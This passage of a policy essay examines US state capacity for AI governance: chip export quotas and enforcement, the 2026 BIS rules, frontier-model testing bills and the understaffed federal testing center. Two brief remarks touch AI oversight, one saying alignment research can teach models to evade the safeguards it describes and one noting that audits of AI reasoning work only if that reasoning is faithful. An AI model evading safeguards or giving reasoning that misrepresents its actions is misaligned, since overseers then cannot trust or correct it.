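Ruiz and Ball also discussed a possible chip policy. The administration had recently lifted its ban on selling China the H20, one of Nvidia's less powerful AI chips, and Nvidia was planning the B30A, with half the performance of its best chip. Ruiz noted in the transcript that IFP, then his employer, saw significant risk in the H20 sales.

Ball thought there was a legitimate case for selling China more chips, because doing so might keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware, provided the United States also tightened its controls on the machines that make chips. But officials cannot administer a policy of "some chips to China" until someone specifies how many chips and how powerful they can be. Ball suggested numerical limits on how far an exported chip could outperform China's best and on how many China could buy. The Taiwanese manufacturer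 TSMC has limited capacity to make advanced chips, so the quota would amount to a rough share of its output, and the industry could plan around it.

Ruiz asked whether American companies should get first refusal on those chips. Ball liked the idea but thought lawyers could easily find a way around it. Ruiz also asked how the government could limit China to a set number of chips when buyers in Malaysia can pass them on to partners in mainland China.

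Suppose the quota is 100,000 chips a year. Nvidia sells exactly that many to approved Chinese customers, and middlemen in Malaysia resell another 60,000 to China. China ends up with 160,000 chips, although the records of direct sales show compliance. To enforce the quota, BIS would have to find the other 60,000 by learning who is behind the Malaysian buyers, noticing when chips leave the data centers that bought them, and gathering enough proof to punish someone.

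Ball answered that it doesn't matter how big a government's guns are if it doesn't know who is breaking the law, or where. The plan therefore recommends that the intelligence agencies work more closely with BIS, and he said it "boggles the mind" how much useful information they were failing to share. The plan also recommends exploring ways to verify where chips are, though Ball said he was not technical enough to judge whether this was feasible or would create a security weakness.

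Kratsios had made Ruiz's argument about enforcement a week after the plan came out. At a Center for Strategic and International Studies event, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), he said that even the best export controls run into trouble when the agency enforcing them is "resource constrained." His interviewer, Gregory Allen, said that intelligence agencies had helped enforce export controls during the Cold War and stopped in the 1990s, so the plan would revive an old practice.

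Kratsios was less worried about smuggling from large data centers. The equipment comes in racks that weigh tons, he said, and checking on it is a matter of "physically just counting." But someone with access to the building has to do the counting, and smugglers can also get chips elsewhere. Kratsios paid more attention to Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. He thought that checking customers' identities and monitoring for very large training runs would together catch the ones that mattered.

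### Chip controls up to December 2026

Something close to Ball's quota became policy within months. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips.

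The rule caps a product's total shipments to China and Macau at 50% of what the seller has shipped to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia sells a million H200s at home, it can send up to 500,000 to China. The cap therefore rises with American sales. The exporter must also certify that the Chinese sales will not delay any American order, which resembles the first refusal Ruiz had asked about. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and the Chinese customer must screen for unauthorized remote users.

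A seller can meet all these conditions and chips can still reach China through other countries. BIS also has to assess the paperwork. It expected the rule to add about 100 license applications a year, while it was losing experienced licensing staff.

BIS addressed the Malaysia problem with a new rule in November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent to these countries would end up elsewhere. Johnson also cited reports that some chips from $12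 billion of deals between Nvidia and a Chinese company, Megaspeed, may have gone to China.

In Ruiz's example, BIS could now examine the Malaysian buyer before the chips shipped, but it would still need a way to know where they went afterward.

The November rule also covers the remote access that had worried Kratsios. An exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center providing significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for significant computing power is equivalent to about 570 chips at the performance limit in the January rule. BIS counts linked data centers together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's work across them. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

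The timing of the two rules fits Ball's view of presidential backing better than Ruiz's theory that procedure slows government down. BIS issued the January rule less than six weeks after Trump's announcement. It said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide chip licensing system, and would replace it, but it took 18 months to formally rescind most of that rule. Export control law lets BIS issue rules without asking for public comment first, and it used that power both times, so the usual rulemaking procedure cannot explain the delay. Possible causes are disagreement over how many chips to sell, the loss of senior staff and Lutnick's habit of deciding things himself.

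The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not write the November rule on its own. Ball had told Ruiz that this administration generally left such rules to Commerce, whereas White House staff had heavily influenced the Biden chip controls. But the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the NSC, without explaining why. Other parts of government can evidently draft a rule when they want it badly enough, but BIS still has to process the licenses and investigate violations.

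Congress may soon add to the chip export controls that the government has to enforce. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to put three export control measures aimed at China into the annual defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, signaled his support for the chip measures on December 3 (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). None of the three was law as of December 5.

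Another of the measures, the Chip Security Act, would turn the plan's suggestion about chip location into a legal requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require exported chips to have a way to check for illegal diversion. The department could choose electronic location checks, periodic audits at the buyer's site or other methods. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, argues that audits should be random or come at very short notice, because a data center expecting an inspection could move the evidence first. Surprise audits in Malaysia or Brazil would also need inspectors who can travel at short notice.

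## Whether execution matters more than the design of AI rules

Congress could order surprise audits of exported chips, but they would catch no smugglers unless somebody went to the data centers and counted the chips. The strong form of the state capacity thesis holds that execution decides how AI policy turns out and that the wording of the rules is secondary. The weak form holds only that a good rule fails when nobody can carry it out. Under the weak form, rules can also fail because they are badly designed, or do damage because capable people enforce them.

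Ruiz's own words support the weak form. In his DOGE essay, he called technology modernization "essential," meaning that it is a necessary condition. When Dean Ball said of the AI Action Plan in their Statecraft interview, "If the White House cares, it'll get done," Ruiz answered that it was "not just about political cover." He didn't rank execution above the content of the policy in either remark.

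Ruiz's theory of bureaucracy is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the claim that execution matters more than design. If most frustrations with government come from rules that constrain its staff, as he wrote in October 2025, then somebody designed those rules badly. His series, Statecraft, has covered one example, the federal student aid form (FAFSA). The Education Department's attempt to simplify the form went badly wrong in 2023, and Jeremy Singer, the president of College Board, spent six months there helping to make the next launch work. The notes to Singer's episode list "the problems caused by precise drafting in Congress" among the topics. It makes little sense to ask whether design or execution mattered more in a case like this, because the design got in the way of the execution.

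Good design can also reduce the capacity a policy needs. Ball wanted less emphasis on building data centers on federal land because he did not think land was the obstacle. Ruiz added a note to the transcript saying his IFP colleagues thought the real benefit was having one authority handle siting, permits and approvals. Ball also criticized the design of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which he said was too complex and sorted countries into strange groups that offended people. He still favored a global licensing rule without those features.

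### Ruiz's questions about AI safety

Near the end of their interview, Ruiz asked Ball about his suggestion in November 2024 that a Trump administration might be a better home for AI safety concerns than a Harris one. About a year later, Ball said he felt great about it. He argued that anyone who wants Democrats to act on catastrophic risk has to explain why it is a problem for teachers' unions and the party's other constituencies, while Republicans respond to big, simple objectives. He thought Republicans were ready to care about keeping AI under human control, but worried that they would refight their battles over social media. Ruiz did not follow up on this answer.

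At a conference in Berkeley in October 2025, Ruiz asked Michael Kratsios what he would say to the hosts, who tend to be more worried about AI than Kratsios is. According to the Statecraft transcript, Kratsios replied that no administration had been more committed to bringing Americans the benefits of technology. He said the United States was in a race and could not assume that other countries would go along with its choices, so it should get the world to use American AI. He added that American companies think carefully about how to develop the technology. He did not name a risk that the government was preparing for.

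Both questions were about the administration's attitude. Ruiz did not ask either man who in the government would examine a dangerous model, or what would happen if it failed. Constraints on what Kratsios could discuss limited what Ruiz could ask him, but Ruiz still missed natural chances to apply the capacity argument to AI safety.

### A test case: mandatory testing of frontier models

Ruiz does not seem to have applied his argument to mandatory government testing of the most advanced AI models either. But the proposal is a good test case for his argument, because Congress now has three bills on the subject and the government already has a small testing office. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the bills in early December. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

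| Bill | Who would test | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Developers need approval before releasing a model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

The existing office, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It was previously called the AI Safety Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name follows the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence," which Terrill (2026) reported in November in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*.

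Testing AI models depends first on legal authority. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. However good the center's staff are, they cannot make a company take part. The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August 2026, but Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the metrics or the start date. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

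The law then has to say which models it covers. Suppose it covers every model trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. A developer that finds a more efficient training method could build an equally dangerous model below the threshold, and the testers would never see it. That would be a failure of design. Letting officials adjust the threshold would help, but only if some of them follow the technology closely enough to know when to move it.

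Expert staffing is the most obvious capacity problem. Congress gave the center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. At the $159,000 top-grade salary Scott Kupor cited, the full amount would pay about 60 people and leave nothing for benefits or computing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the British counterpart's budget at about eight times as much. The center hired a director in April, but he was fired within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been serving as acting director.

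A bill to write the center into law shows how a law's design can cause a staff shortage. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year and cap the number of "critical technical experts" the center could hire. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the money insufficient. He offered amendments to raise the funding to $100 million and remove the cap, but withdrew both, saying nobody yet knew the right numbers.

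The testers also need access to the model early enough for their findings to matter. If a law applied only to public releases, a company could use a dangerous model internally for months before anyone outside examined it. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use as well. But evaluators inside a company need security clearances for the most sensitive work, and the government has to protect what they learn. Ball told Ruiz he had heard people say that private data centers might be more secure than classified ones, because the government doesn't update its standards and following them becomes a box-checking exercise.

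The quality of a test depends on the tester's independence as well as skill. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies choose. An assessor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. MONITOR and FRONTIER would spare the government from running every test, but officials would still need enough expertise to notice a weak one. Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. If developers can choose those auditors, the conflict of interest remains.

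Finally, somebody has to turn the result into a binding decision. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could block a release. That would send a technical decision with large commercial consequences to an office where, under Howard Lutnick, ordinary contracts have waited for a signature. The design of the rule determines what kind of mistake an understaffed agency will make. If a developer needs approval, as under MONITOR, a shortage of reviewers delays safe and dangerous models alike. If a developer may go ahead unless officials object within, say, 30 days, the same shortage lets dangerous models through.

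The timing involves a similar trade-off. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues call the 18 months a very long wait given the pace of AI. They are right, but an office with $10 million and an acting director would struggle to put evaluators inside every leading company much sooner.

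This example counts against the strong form of the thesis, because even excellent testers cannot make up for a law that doesn't cover the model or doesn't let anyone stop it. The example supports the weak form, since every one of the bills would require the government to do far more than the center can do now.

### Whether the real obstacle is political will

One objection is that governments fail to control AI because leaders don't want to badly enough, and that competence has little to do with it. The testing center's record strongly supports this, since no hiring rule forced Congress to give it so little money. Caleb Watney, who co-founded IFP and now heads public policy at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates that a center able to do what the AI Action Plan asks of it would cost about $84 million a year. In his 2026 essay *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, he calls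 this "chump change" for the government and blames inertia, prioritization and low political salience for the failure to spend it.

The best reply is that political will arrives suddenly, but capacity takes time to build. Watney expects long quiet periods in AI policy, broken by bursts of lawmaking like the one in security policy after September 11. A crisis might persuade Congress to multiply the center's budget in a week, but the center would still have to recruit specialists at federal pay, get them security clearances and work out how to test the model that caused the alarm. Ruiz gave a similar answer when Ball raised political cover.

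But the objection changes where a reformer should start. Easier hiring procedures would do little for an office that has no money to hire. At the testing center, at least, political neglect seems to have caused much of the incapacity, and Ruiz misses that by emphasizing internal rules.

### Whether a more capable state would do more harm

A government that can inspect every frontier model can also use inspections to punish companies it dislikes or protect its friends. That would still count as state capacity under Ruiz's definition.

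Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the administration will alter or mute the center's findings in deference to the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why.

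Keeping the center weak offers little protection, though, because an office without a permanent director or its own statute is probably easier to pressure than a large one with a legal duty to publish. Weak government also has its dangers. Sam Hammond, the economist on Ruiz's 2024 panel, later appeared on a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, where the host said he thought Hammond saw two bad end states for AI. In one, a few states and companies hold unprecedented power. In the other, power spreads so widely that it causes uncontrollable chaos, which makes the first outcome more likely.

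Watney's answer is to strengthen both the executive branch and the institutions that oversee it. He wants Congress to have much more capacity to oversee how the government uses AI. One proposal he likes would use cryptographic proofs to let oversight committees and inspectors general audit the written reasoning of government AI systems while keeping its contents confidential. These audits would be useful only to the extent that the written reasoning reflects what the systems actually do.

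Checks like these also constrain officials, so they can conflict with Ruiz's general advice to remove constraints. But removing a constraint can also improve oversight. Ruiz told Ball that Statecraft's institutional position was that the government classifies far too much. Ball agreed, and said that officials sometimes classify a policy discussion to keep people out of the room. Cutting needless secrecy would let more of the government's experts take part and make the work easier to oversee. Requirements to document decisions are harder to reconcile with his advice, because they slow an agency down, but without them nobody outside could tell whether it had cleared a model for good reasons.

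### Whether AI makes the debate obsolete

At the Bottlenecks Conference in San Francisco in September 2024, Ruiz asked Hammond and Jennifer Pahlka whether AI would "make the whole state capacity debate obsolete," since a shortage of good civil servants might stop mattering if AI can do their work.

The argument has some merit, because AI agents could draft the rules, review license applications and run thousands of tests on a new model, work that now requires scarce specialists. A center with 60 people might then do the work of several hundred.

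But more labor wouldn't fix much of what slows government down. The essay Pahlka published the same month as the panel mentions 300 security controls. An AI system could write the paperwork for all of them in an afternoon, but the same managers would still have to sign it, and compliance officers would have even less reason to shorten the list. Agencies also have to get the technology in the first place, and at the end of his interview with Ruiz, Ball was still wondering why the White House couldn't use Google Docs.

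*Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global policy center, argues that capable bureaucracies will become more important as AI advances. It predicts that the advantage will go to states that change their processes, structures and hiring to make use of AI. Its reasoning implies that a government that can't reorganize itself will get little from the tools.

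If the center used one company's model to test that company's next model, someone independent would have to check that the evaluator was reliable. AI can reduce the number of people needed for this work, but those who remain have to be good enough to know when to distrust it.

### Watney's case for institutions that can adapt

Watney comes closer than Ruiz to a full argument that institutions should take priority in AI policy. He starts from uncertainty about which technical rules would be wise. Two or three years ago, he writes, AI safety researchers agreed that models should learn from research on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people want. The emerging view is that developers should keep that research out of the training data, because it can teach models to evade the safeguards it describes. A law mandating the earlier practice would now require something many experts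 consider dangerous.

He concludes that the best hedge is to build institutions, inside and outside government, that can learn quickly, act on what they learn and keep mistakes fixable. Capable institutions, in his terms, have the legal authority, flexible funding, technical talent and "implementation muscle" to reach their goals. Wise ones also use good judgment under uncertainty. He proposes, among other things, a reserve of cleared engineers who can move between the AI labs and public service, and an accident investigator modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board. Frazier, Watney and Carson (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, also set near-term regulation aside to discuss talent pipelines, research funding and expertise in Congress.

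This goes well beyond anything Ruiz has written about AI, and having been Watney's colleague at IFP is no reason to attribute it to him. It also isn't the strong form of the thesis, because Watney counts legal authority as part of capacity and wants experts to work out the details and legislative language of AI laws before a crisis, so that Congress doesn't pass whatever happens to be available.

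His claim that a well-funded testing center has "essentially no downside" is too confident, given the reports about White House influence. Flexibility is also risky, because an agency that can quickly revise its tests when the evidence changes can also revise them when a company complains or a new president takes office. Watney wants support from both parties so that each administration will revise the institutions it inherits rather than tear them down. The testing center has stayed in the Commerce Department through one change of administration, but it has been renamed twice and had no permanent director as of November 2026.
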